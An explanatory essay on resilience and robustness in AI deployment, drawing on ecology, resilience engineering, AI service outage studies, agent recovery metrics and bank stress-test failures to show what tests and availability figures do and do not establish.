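# Resilience as a Design Goal for AI Deployment

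## The meanings of robustness, resilience and recovery

Resilience is the ability of a system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, including unforeseen ones. The idea entered ecology in the 1970s and safety engineering in the early 2000s, and people who build and govern AI now apply it to AI systems and to the societies that rely on them. Robustness, a closely related idea, is the ability to keep working unchanged under a specified range of disturbances.

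Robustness concerns whether a system will keep working under stress, and resilience concerns what happens if it fails. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to answer its customers. Before launch, the bank can test the system on abusive messages, garbled input and heavy traffic. The results help show whether the system will keep working, but not whether staff would notice a run of wrong answers, could switch the system off, and could still answer customers by telephone afterwards.

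An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. General-purpose models can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing text or code and producing images. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. Deployment means putting a model to real use, whether by offering it to the public or by running it on a company's internal work. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as in fraud or a cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from nominees of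 more than 30 countries, distinguishes misuse from malfunction, where the system fails without anyone intending harm.

The same report illustrates why both questions matter. In 2025, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards are meant to help the system withstand misuse, but it is still unclear what happens once somebody gets round them.

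### Holling's two properties

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) begins by contrasting engineered devices with ecological systems. An engineered device performs specific tasks under a narrow range of predictable conditions, so its users care about constancy and want every small departure corrected at once. A fish population or a forest keeps facing unexpected conditions, so whether it survives matters more than whether its numbers stay constant.

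Holling, an ecologist, gave each concern its own property. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is its ability to absorb change and still persist, with the same relationships among its parts. He pictured the difference as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. A ball that starts low in the bowl rolls back to the bottom. A ball that starts high enough swings out through the gap and does not come back. Stability is about how the ball behaves near the bottom, resilience about how large the safe region is and how high the gap lies. (Turning either into a number is a separate problem.)

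A system can be very unstable and still very resilient. The spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada, had six outbreaks between the early 1700s and the time Holling wrote, and was very rare between them. An outbreak needs mature fir and a run of unusually dry years. The insects then multiply beyond the control of their predators and parasites, and kill so many trees that their own numbers collapse. Spruce and birch suffer less and survive, but young fir grows up and crowds them until the next outbreak. Without the outbreaks, fir would displace the other trees. Holling called this forest "highly unstable" and argued that the instability was the reason for its "enormous resilience".

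In the Great Lakes, by contrast, the water buffers the climate, and fish populations varied relatively little. Intensive fishing for sturgeon, herring and whitefish brought high harvests for a long period, but the steadiness of the catch did not show how close the populations were to collapse. The collapse was sudden, and none of the three showed any sign of returning to its former abundance after the fishing eased.

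Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, renamed the pair. "Engineering resilience" covers resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and the speed of return to it. This is roughly what he called stability, not resilience, in 1973. "Ecological resilience" is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before its structure changes. He linked engineering resilience to fail-safe design, which tries to prevent failure, and ecological resilience to "safe-fail" design, which expects failure and tries to keep it survivable.

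He also argued that pursuing engineering resilience can erode ecological resilience. In the grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed in intense pulses with periods of recovery between them, which kept two groups of grasses in balance, one productive and the other able to survive drought. Ranchers replaced the pulses with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. The productive grasses took over and output rose for a while, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could then turn the land to woody shrub.

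Holling recognized that birds and mammals look like a counterexample to the case against tight control, because they flourish while holding their body temperature in a narrow band close to the lethal level. He collected data on the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive, and found that it spans about 40 degrees centigrade for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for warm-blooded animals. Tight control did go with a narrower survivable range. This supports the weaker claim that control reduces resilience in the part of the system under control, though the benefits sometimes justify that loss.

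### Woods's four senses

According to Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, helped found the field of resilience engineering in the early 2000s in response to several NASA accidents, including the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia. By the mid-2010s, people were using "resilience" in so many ways that Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, sorted the uses into four concepts.

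Rebound is the return to equilibrium after a trauma. In *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, Eisenberg illustrates it with the crew that repairs power lines after a storm. Woods includes robustness among his four concepts because many writers use "resilience" as a synonym for it. Eisenberg's example of robustness is a power line on composite poles, which can stay up through the disaster.

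Woods's third sense is graceful extensibility, a term he coined. Every system has finite resources and therefore a boundary beyond which it can't handle events. A brittle system collapses quickly at that boundary, while a gracefully extensible one draws in new resources, changes its priorities and keeps meeting its most important goals. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) gives the example of a hospital emergency room after a mass casualty event. This fits the idea better than the backup generator that Eisenberg offers for the same sense, because people buy generators with blackouts already in mind, and preparing for an expected problem is close to robustness.

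Sustained adaptability, the last of the four, is the capacity to keep adapting as conditions change and new surprises arise. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, finds it in companies that run large web services. Demand keeps growing, the infrastructure keeps changing, and outages and near outages are common even at the best companies. These companies assume anomalies will occur and plan for them. They also study how their staff caught earlier ones, even though they expect the next to be different.

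Woods reserves "resilience" for these last two senses because of a trade-off. He cites the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who found that systems tuned for expected disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones. Better tuning raises average performance but also the share of failures that are very large. If that is right, adding more ordinary robustness will not produce resilience. In Woods's account, most organisations avoid collapse because people depart from the plan when it stops fitting, often so smoothly that managers never notice.

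### Whether resilience includes robustness

Bengio and colleagues devote part of their report to building societal resilience, which they define as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The last three have clear precedents in earlier work. Absorbing shocks is Holling's ecological resilience, recovering is rebound, and adapting covers much of what Woods means by his last two senses of resilience. Resisting shocks overlaps with robustness, and researchers disagree about whether resilience should include it.

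Bennis (2025), in *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, an article on wireless networks, contrasts robustness with resilience. A robust network maintains its performance under a limited and known range of stresses, and engineers fix its design in advance, usually by adding spare capacity. Such a network can withstand the loss of some number of nodes and still fail when it loses more. A resilient network is designed on the assumption that something unforeseen will get through, and it reconfigures itself while running. The two concepts still overlap in Bennis's account, because he calls robustness a precursor that contributes to resilience and lists resistance among the ways a resilient system responds.

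Others treat robustness as part of resilience. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, gives resilience two independent dimensions, robustness and adaptivity, and says a resilient system must both withstand shocks and recover from them. Forest Research's *The resilience concept*, written for woodland managers, divides resilience into resistance, recovery, adaptation and transformation. Holling's engineering resilience also includes resistance.

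Whether resilience includes robustness is partly a question of wording, but the answer affects how people spend money. Under a definition that includes it, an organisation can harden its systems, do nothing about recovery, and truthfully report that it has invested in resilience. Excluding robustness means that prevention doesn't count, so a service that fails every week and recovers each time looks better than one that seldom fails. The inclusive definition does less harm, as long as its parts keep separate names.

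From here on, resilience has its wide meaning, which covers all four verbs and includes unforeseen shocks. Robustness is the narrower ability to keep working unchanged under specified disturbances. It contributes to resilience but does not guarantee its other parts. A shock is a failure, attack or misuse that pushes a system below its normal function. Recovery is the return to an acceptable level of function after a loss, though not necessarily to the earlier state.

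### Reliability, safety and antifragility

Reliability is a statistical measure. In Bennis's example, a wireless link with 99 per cent reliability loses at most one packet in a hundred over a set period, given known kinds of uncertainty. This does not rule out a long unbroken run of losses. Similarly, a service that is up 99 per cent of the year may fail for a few seconds at a time or for three and a half days in a row, and only the long outage tests anyone's ability to recover.

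Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a system can have either safety or resilience without the other. A machine that shuts down at the first sign of trouble may be very safe while giving poor service. Resilience can also be unwelcome, as it is to farmers in the case of insect pests, which Holling observed are extremely hard to drive to extinction because their populations are so resilient. The University of Minnesota's *The Term 'Resilience' Is Everywhere* likewise warns that not every use of the word assumes that resilience is desirable. A criminal operation that rebuilds itself each time the police close its accounts is resilient. Woods and Hollnagel, in *Prologue*, describe safety work as dominated by hindsight, with most of the effort going into preventing a repeat of the last accident.

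"Antifragile" is the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's word for things that gain from disorder. Antifragility is a stronger property than resilience, which requires only that a system survive disorder. The African grasslands were somewhat antifragile, since pulses of grazing helped to keep drought-resistant grasses in place. Web companies that deliberately tolerate small failures also come close, but they gain only if people study each failure and change something in response.

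### Two test cases

The composite power pole survives storms that would bring down a wooden one, but Eisenberg notes that it costs more and makes rebound harder. By the definitions above, the pole is robust, and how much it adds to the grid's resilience depends on how often storms exceed its limit. An AI counterpart would be an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, released with safeguards that are very hard to remove. The safeguards may prevent misuse while they hold, but if somebody does remove them, the developer cannot recall the copies.

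The budworm forest recovers from outbreaks but hardly resists them. Each one kills most of the mature fir, and the forest then grows back. Whether this counts as recovery at an acceptable level depends on who is judging. An ecologist sees a system persisting, while the owner of a pulp mill sees decades without timber. A comparable case in software is a coding agent that often breaks the program it is working on, where engineers can undo every change within minutes. Its failures do little harm because they are reversible. If the same agent could send payments, some of its failures would be hard to reverse and would do more harm, even though the agent itself would be no worse.

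Resilience also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Schweitzer points out that when an earthquake destroys a bridge, outside authorities decide to rebuild it and do the work, so the bridge does not recover by itself. Similarly, an AI model needs its developer or operator to restore an earlier version, which they can do only if they have kept that version and know that something is wrong. The model, the service built on it and the society that uses the service can therefore differ in resilience. Bennis adds that resilient parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a resilient whole.

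## How loss and recovery are measured

Holling's picture of a ball in a bowl shows how stability differs from resilience, but it can't be used to measure the loss from a particular shock or compare how well services recover. Earthquake engineers needed such measurements to decide which buildings and pipelines to strengthen. In *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, Bruneau and colleagues (2003) introduced a curve for this purpose, which researchers in other fields have since adopted.

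### The recovery curve

Let Q(t) be the quality of a service at time t, on a scale from 0 (nothing works) to 100 (everything works as normal). At a shock, Q drops. As repairs proceed it climbs back. The loss is the area between the curve and the line at 100, from the shock to the end of the recovery:

loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

Dividing the result by 100 converts it to service-days, where one service-day is the loss of the whole service for one day. If a service drops by 60 points at once and recovers in a straight line over ten days, the area is triangular and equals ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 point-days, or 3 service-days.

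The depth of the drop shows how much function the shock removed, and so how much a backup would have had to cover. The duration shows how long users had to cope. The final level shows whether the system returned to its original level. The area combines depth and duration, which is convenient but loses information. A total outage of one day and a 10 per cent loss lasting ten days both lose one service-day, but only the total outage would leave every customer of a bank unable to report a stolen card.

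How fast a system breaks down also matters. Schweitzer describes a classical engineering picture in which breakdown is fast and recovery is slow, so it helps to slow the breakdown and intervene before the system reaches its lowest point. He interprets the 2008 financial crisis in this way, with central banks gaining time and accepting that some smaller banks would fail. He adds that the picture stops working in a volatile system, where breakdown and recovery overlap and a slow recovery may not finish before the next shock. One can still add up the area over a year, but can no longer tell which part of it belongs to which shock.

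### Failure rates, recovery times and availability

Operators seldom draw the whole curve. They record when failures start and end, and summarise the record in a few averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average stretch of normal working between one failure and the next. Time to detect runs from the start of a fault until a person or a monitor notices it. Time to recover runs from the start of the fault to the return of acceptable service, and its average is the mean time to recover (MTTR). Availability, the share of time for which the service works, follows from two of these:

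availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A service that runs for an average of 99 hours before failing and then takes one hour to recover has an availability of 99 per cent. This calculation treats the service as either up or down, and it is correct only if the recovery time includes the time before anyone noticed the failure.

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) studied eight public AI services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, using notices the companies published up to August 2024. Its worked example is a major ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. Complaints on Downdetector, a website where users report faults, began to climb at about 17:30, but OpenAI didn't start investigating until 17:56. It identified the problem at 20:39, had a fix in place at 20:49 and declared the incident over at 20:56.

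The official time to resolve is three hours. The search for the cause took 2.7 hours and the repair took ten minutes, so a faster repair would have saved ten minutes at most. The three hours leave out about the first 26 minutes of the outage, because the count begins when the operator starts to investigate. The slower an operator is to notice a fault, the more of the outage its record leaves out. Of 537 incident reports that Chu and colleagues sorted, 62 don't allow even this much analysis, because they contain only the final message that the incident was over, with no starting time.

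Availability also depends on how an operator counts partial outages. OpenAI counts a minute in which a minority of users lose service as 0.3 of a minute of outage. ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of outage between February 2023 and August 2024. This weighting cuts the total to 2,744, which raises availability over the period from about 99.4 per cent to about 99.7. Some discount is reasonable, but a fixed discount amounts to setting Q at 70 for every partial outage, whether it affected one user in a hundred or one in three.

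Users' complaints provide a check on operators' records, and the data are more recent. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026), the network-testing company Ookla counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its median number of complaints on Downdetector in the United States. Four major AI apps had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. The increase is evidence that more people had problems, but not that the services became eight times less reliable. If the median covers the whole period, a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily in 2026 even if it failed no more often.

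### A rare long outage against frequent short ones

Consider two imaginary systems. System A fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, and loses all service for 30 days each time. System B fails twice a year and loses 40 per cent of its service for one day. The expected yearly loss is the number of failures a year, times the depth, times the duration:

- System A: 0.1 × 1 × 30 = 3 service-days a year
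- System B: 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 service-days a year

A causes nearly four times as much loss as B on average, but someone who tried both systems for a year would probably conclude that B causes more. If failures arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rate × t). Over one year, this is e^(−0.1), about 90 per cent, for A and e^(−2), about 14 per cent, for B, so a one-year trial will usually show failures only in B. The trial would have to last 23 years to have a 90 per cent chance of showing even one failure in A.

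A and B have similar availability, at 99.2 and 99.5 per cent respectively, if any loss of service counts as downtime. Real services differ in the same way, though less sharply. Chu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's failures took longer to resolve than Claude's but happened less often, so ranking the two by either figure alone would have misled a customer.

The comparison so far assumes that service always recovers after a failure. Suppose instead that losses are permanent, and that each failure removes all of A's remaining service or 40 per cent of B's. After one year, A has on average 90 per cent of its service left and B has 45 per cent, so A is much the better system under this assumption.

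| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 0.1 | 2 |
| Service lost in each failure | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of a year without failure | about 90% | about 14% |
| Expected loss in a year, with recovery in 30 days (A) or one day (B) | 3 service-days | 0.8 service-days |
| Expected loss in the first year, with no recovery | about 18 service-days | about 114 service-days |

The ranking reverses because A's only weakness was the length of its outages. Without counting their duration, A loses 0.1 of its service a year and B loses 0.8. A is therefore worse only if its recoveries take more than eight times as long as B's, and in the original example they take thirty times as long. Recovery times don't help compare permanent harm, because when neither system recovers, both losses last until the end of the period considered, and the systems differ only in how often they fail and how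 much service they lose each time.

### Losses that the usual figures miss

A system may come back in a worse state than before. If a service returns to 95 per cent of its former quality and stays there, the incident log shows a short recovery and a closed case, but the service keeps losing the equivalent of 18 full days of service a year. After 600 days, the accumulated loss equals that of one of System A's month-long outages. The measured loss depends on when the operator stops counting, and it disappears if the operator treats 95 per cent as the new baseline.

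Reporting the final level alongside the area avoids this. As a further safeguard, Bennis proposes two measures: recoverability, which is whether a system returns to its required function within a set time, and durability, which is whether it then keeps that function for a set time. A service that comes back for an hour and fails again would meet the first requirement but not the second. But a lower final level is not always a bad result. Schweitzer argues that transforming a system is often more promising than restoring its past condition. A rebuilt service may do less of what Q originally measured and more of something that users now need.

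Silent degradation, a fault in which a system keeps answering on time while its answers get worse, may never register as an outage. Suppose an update makes a bank's AI assistant answer one question in five wrongly, staff notice after ten days, and they restore the old version within an hour. If Q stands for the share of questions that get a correct answer, the bank has lost two service-days, nearly all of them before detection. If Q stands for the share that get a reply, it has lost nothing and availability is 100 per cent. Even two service-days may be too low, because a wrong answer about a payment can do more damage than no answer. (How many wrong answers a service can tolerate is for its operator to decide.)

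*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5 per cent of the severe generative AI incidents, the service returned a bad result without reporting an error, for example because the model produced poor answers or a content filter malfunctioned. Monitors like the paper's example, which raised an alarm when more than 4 per cent of calls failed within an hour, cannot catch calls that succeed but return gibberish.

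People, not monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of that gap probably reflects immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Staff also took longer to bring the AI incidents under control, 1.12 units of time on average against 0.65. (Microsoft's policy kept the actual unit confidential.)

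*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later study from Microsoft, found that monitors caught about 74 per cent of 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025. At least 155 of those incidents produced an error code, a message that a request had failed, so the 74 per cent applies to visible failures and gives little idea of how many silent ones went unnoticed. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu recommend more adaptive monitoring to catch silent degradation, including on parts of the service with little traffic.

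Averages across users also hide who bears the loss. If Q falls to 95 for a day, every customer may have lost a twentieth of their requests, or one customer in twenty may have lost all of theirs. About 96 per cent of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied affected a single endpoint (one of the addresses through which customers reach a model). They take this as a sign of effective containment, which it is for the service as a whole, but customers who depended on the affected endpoint may have had no service at all.

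OpenAI's status page notice *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) says that the published availability is an aggregate and that a customer's own figure may vary with subscription tier, model and features. Separate recovery curves for different groups of users would show these differences, and an operator could then publish the figure for the worst-served group beside the average.

Even an accurate mean is a poor guide when losses are rare but extreme. System A's expected loss is 3 service-days a year, but it usually loses none, and about one year in ten it loses 30. An organisation that could survive losing five days but not thirty needs to know the probability of losing more than five in a year. That probability is almost 10 per cent for A and less than one in a million for B, because B would have to fail at least thirteen times.

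Both calculations require known failure rates and loss sizes. For real systems, people have to estimate these from past failures, and the largest failure may not have happened yet. Suppose the chance that an outage lasts longer than x hours is x^(−1.1), for any x above one. About half of all outages end within two hours, but the mean is 11 hours because a few last extremely long. Only about 7 per cent of outages exceed the mean, and nearly a quarter of records of twenty outages would include none that long. Anyone estimating the mean from such a record would get a figure that is far too low. If the exponent were −1 instead of −1.1, the mean would be infinite.

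### Recovery metrics for AI agents

Since 2025 several researchers have tried to measure recovery within AI agents, where the fault is often a wrong step rather than a server failure. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapted mean time to recover to groups of agents that share a task. The test system searched a collection of news articles and scored how well the best match fitted the query. A score below 0.6 usually counted as a fault. The system then replanned, retried the tool, rolled back to an earlier state or asked a human for approval. Over 200 runs, the median recovery took 6.21 seconds. Retrying a tool was fastest, at 4.46 seconds, and human approval was slowest, at 12.22 seconds.

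Or simulated the delays, including the human's, so these times are not evidence about agents in use. The reported uptime is also wrong. Or gives a mean time between faults of 6.73 seconds and concludes that the system spent roughly 8 to 10 per cent of its time on recovery. His formula, the availability formula above, gives an uptime of 6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21), or about 52 per cent, so recovery took up nearly half the time. If the 6.73 seconds run from the start of one fault to the start of the next, as one step of his procedure suggests, uptime is about 8 per cent.

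Because a few long recoveries, such as those that wait for a person, can distort the mean, Or recommends the median. But the long recoveries may be the ones that matter for planning. Of his 200 runs, 21 involved human approval. If each of those had taken an hour, the median would still be 6.21 seconds, but the mean would exceed six minutes.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures recovery by effort instead of time. It compares ten methods for controlling a robot with a language model, on 400 household tasks in a simulator, and quantifies three of Woods's four senses of resilience. The measure of rebound is recovery cost, which is the extra planning, movement and risk between the moment a robot departs from its normal course and the moment it returns to acceptable execution, scaled by the work still to do. The measure of robustness is how much the robot's behaviour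 fluctuates after a small change in instructions or conditions. The measure of graceful extensibility is stress capacity, the most severe disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which performance stays acceptable. The study leaves out the fourth sense, sustained adaptability, as too hard to observe directly during a task.

Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share of tasks, 56.3 and 55.8 per cent. Reflexion's recovery cost was nearly five times CoPAL's, 57.3 against 11.9, a difference that the success rates do not show. No method led on every measure. AgentEvolver had a fairly low recovery cost, 19.2, but the lowest stress capacity of all the methods, 0.21 against CoPAL's 0.85.

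Improving one quality could also make another worse. A change meant to help robots cope with severe stress raised task completion from 83 to 92 per cent but nearly tripled recovery cost. This fits the trade-offs that Woods described. Nobody has yet checked whether the scores carry over to physical robots.

A system can have a low recovery cost partly because it does not recover from the hard cases at all. ReAct, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, had the lowest recovery cost, at 6.5, but completed only 38.5 per cent of the tasks.

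*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) compares three designs for agents that use software tools. ReAct took 1 to 2.5 seconds to recover from a failed tool, and the paper's proposed router took less than a millisecond. The third design silently skipped steps and ran to the end under some combinations of failures that its designers had not anticipated. The paper classes the recovery time in those cases as "effectively infinite". An average that left out such runs would make the design look better than it is, so the share of failures that end in recovery should appear beside any recovery time.

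Recovery rates are easy to define badly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, lists a measure by Al Shikh and colleagues called multi-step task resilience. It divides the number of tasks in which an agent recovers from its own early errors or from ambiguities by the number of all multi-step tasks. Read literally, this definition gives a score of zero to an agent that never needs to recover and a high score to one that often makes errors but usually recovers. Dividing only by the tasks in which something went wrong would fix this.

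Counting recoveries properly requires examining whole runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a preprint in which Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 agent runs step by step, covering more than 63,000 steps, and recorded how each failure began, developed and, in some cases, ended in recovery. A pass or fail result would not show when a run became unrecoverable or whether the agent had missed a chance to recover.

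Vogel and colleagues (2024) also warn against treating recovery time as a fixed property of a system. When they injected faults into software and measured recovery directly, they overturned others' published findings and found that a fault could have a different effect from one failure to the next. A claim about recovery therefore has to state the kind of fault, when it occurred, the workload and the configuration.

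## What passing a stress test shows, and what it leaves open

A stress test is a trial of a system against chosen adverse scenarios, usually with a pass mark. Like a measured recovery time, a pass holds only for the conditions of the trial. Most people who rely on a pass want a broader conclusion, that the system will cope with whatever it meets in use. To get there they need three premises:

- The scenarios cover the threats that the system will really face.
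- The system behaves in use as it did under test.
- Conditions stay close to those that the testers assumed.

If any of these assumptions is false, passing the test gives little reason to expect the system to cope. Learning from a failure requires fewer assumptions, since one bad result in a realistic scenario is enough to reveal a weakness.

Banks provide unusually good evidence on all three premises, because supervisors have published scenarios, pass marks and results since 2009, and some banks got into trouble soon after passing. A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 92 has capital of 8, so it can lose 5 and still repay everyone. Supervisors usually express capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, with risky assets counting for more. A bank's liquidity is its ability to pay people who want their money back today. A bank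 with ample capital can still run out of cash, because it has lent most of its money for years and can't recall it at short notice.

### The American test of 2009

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and other US supervisors tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) reports the results. Supervisors chose two economic scenarios running to the end of 2010, one close to the consensus forecast and one with a deeper and longer recession. They estimated each firm's losses and income in the worse scenario, then calculated how much capital the firm would need at the start to finish with a capital ratio above 6 per cent and a common equity ratio above 4 per cent (common equity is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first).

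The estimated losses were about $600 billion. The loss rate on loans, 9.1 per cent over two years, was higher than in the worst years of the 1930s. All 19 firms had exceeded the regulatory minimum at the end of 2008, yet ten of them needed another $185 billion in total. Asset sales, restructuring and better income than the scenario assumed had reduced that to $74.6 billion by the time the results came out. Each firm had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out, and could apply to the Treasury for capital until it could raise private money.

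By November the ten firms had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009). One of them, the car-finance company GMAC, was still short and needed more public money. The programme repaired shortfalls as well as measuring them, since supervisors attached a deadline and a source of funds to each one. It is hard to say how much of the later calm the programme produced, because the government was supporting the same firms in other ways and already held $216 billion of their preferred shares.

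### Irish banks in 2010

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven fell below the pass mark, a capital ratio of 6 per cent, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (CEBS, 2010) shows how much the exercise left out. The adverse scenario assumed that the EU economy would stand still in 2010 and shrink by 0.4 per cent in 2011, a much smaller fall than the 4.2 per cent of 2009. The exercise covered capital, but liquidity risks were "not directly stress tested". CEBS included a fall in government bond prices but excluded the possibility of a government default.

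Allied Irish Banks (AIB) passed the 2010 CEBS stress test with 6.5 per cent. *CEBS Stress Test* (AIB, 2010) reports a surplus of €352 million over the pass mark, after assumed loan losses of about €10.4 billion. That surplus depended on how CEBS treated government bonds. The test assumed a write-off of 12.8 per cent on Irish state debt (*AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*, Irish Times), but CEBS applied such write-offs only to bonds that banks held for trading. AIB had €4.1 billion of Irish government debt, none of it held for trading. The same write-off on that debt would have cost about €530 million, more than the surplus.

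The pass also depended on money that AIB did not yet have. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the result assumed AIB would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. By AIB's own figures, the worst scenario would have left it with about €4.8 billion of capital, less than the amount it still had to raise.

In November 2010 Ireland itself needed a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund. AIB and Bank of Ireland, which had passed with 7.1 per cent, both needed further large bailouts (The Irish Times, *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved*). In March 2011 the central bank ran a tougher test and ordered four banks to raise €24 billion (Central Bank of Ireland, *Capital and Liquidity Results Published for Banking Sector*, 2011). AIB's share was €13.3 billion and Bank of Ireland's €5.2 billion, according to figures given to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas,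 2011). The state had already put €46.3 billion into the country's banks.

A severe scenario would not have been enough by itself. Ireland's regulator had run its own test in March 2010, which RTÉ described as more severe than the European one, and that test produced the €7.4 billion requirement. A year later AIB needed nearly twice that amount in additional capital. Honohan explained in *Remarks by Governor Honohan at the Publication of Capital and Liquidity Results* that the banks now had to hold more capital than they would otherwise need because markets doubted them.

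### Dexia in 2011

The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next European test, in July 2011. Its *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l’échelon de l’Union européenne* (2011) gives a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent at the end of the adverse scenario. The benchmark was 5 per cent, so Dexia had €7.9 billion of capital above it. The bank described the test's assumptions as very prudent, particularly on government debt and the cost of funding.

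Governments had to rescue Dexia less than three months after it passed the stress test. According to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*, only eight banks had scored higher in the adverse scenario. Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for the bank's Belgian arm and to guarantee 60 per cent of a pool of risky assets estimated at €90 billion.

Dexia relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and lenders stopped renewing it. Dexia's tables show that the test scenario raised its assumed cost of funding from 2.07 to 4.72 per cent. But the testers also held the balance sheet fixed as it stood in December 2010, which in effect assumed that Dexia could go on borrowing at some price. FIRSTonline blamed the tests for leaving out a default by a euro country. That omission is connected to the assumption about borrowing, because fear of a default was one reason for lenders to withdraw.

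So Dexia's result could be accurate about how much capital the bank would have left after the chosen losses and still be useless for predicting whether it would survive. A larger capital margin would not have helped much, because Dexia did not run out of capital.

### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had never taken the Federal Reserve's supervisory stress test when it failed in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve, SVB's first test was due in 2024. It would have been due in 2020 if Congress and the Federal Reserve had not loosened the rules. After 2018, SVB also no longer had to run its own annual capital test.

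SVB did have to test its liquidity from mid-2022, and those tests gave warning in time. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its inquiry into the bank's failure found that SVB repeatedly failed these internal tests. Managers arranged more funding, but slowly, and they also switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid part of the problem. They had done something similar in April 2022, when SVB was over its own limit for interest-rate risk. Instead of reducing the risk, they changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money in the bank.

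Depositors then behaved differently, withdrawing more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023. Managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, which would have brought the total to about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion over 16 days, so a scenario based on that run would have been far too mild.

Whether SVB would have passed a standard liquidity test depends on the version. Large banks must hold enough liquid assets to cover a 30-day stress, and a reduced form of this rule would have applied to SVB from late 2023. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB would have met the reduced requirement at every month-end from March 2022 onwards. At the end of February 2023, ten days before the bank closed, its score would have been 102.5 per cent. On the full version it would have been 82.6 per cent, a clear fail. (Had either version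 applied, SVB might have managed its cash differently.)

An earlier supervisory test might not have exposed the weakness, because rising interest rates helped bring SVB down. After the failure showed the need for scenarios with rising rates, the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios to its 2024 tests, according to a release archived by Publicnow (2024). In his letter introducing the review, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called for tests with several scenarios and for resilience that did not depend on identifying the right risk in advance (Federal Reserve, 2023).

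These cases show that a bank can pass a stress test comfortably and collapse within months, and that the size of its margin does not indicate how safe it is from a threat the test left out. The cases are well known because the banks failed, so they do not show how often a pass is misleading. Of the 91 banks tested in 2010, 84 passed, and most of those needed no rescue in the following year.

### What a thousand trials without a failure show

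Testers can put thousands of prompts to an AI model in an hour, so they can measure its failure rate in a way that bank supervisors cannot. Even so, a perfect score leaves more room for failure than it appears to. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

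(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 1,000 trials the bound is about 0.3 per cent. At a million uses a day, a failure rate that high would mean about 3,000 failures daily. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trials cannot establish that. Ruling out more than one failure a day at the same level of confidence would take about three million trials without a failure.

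| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

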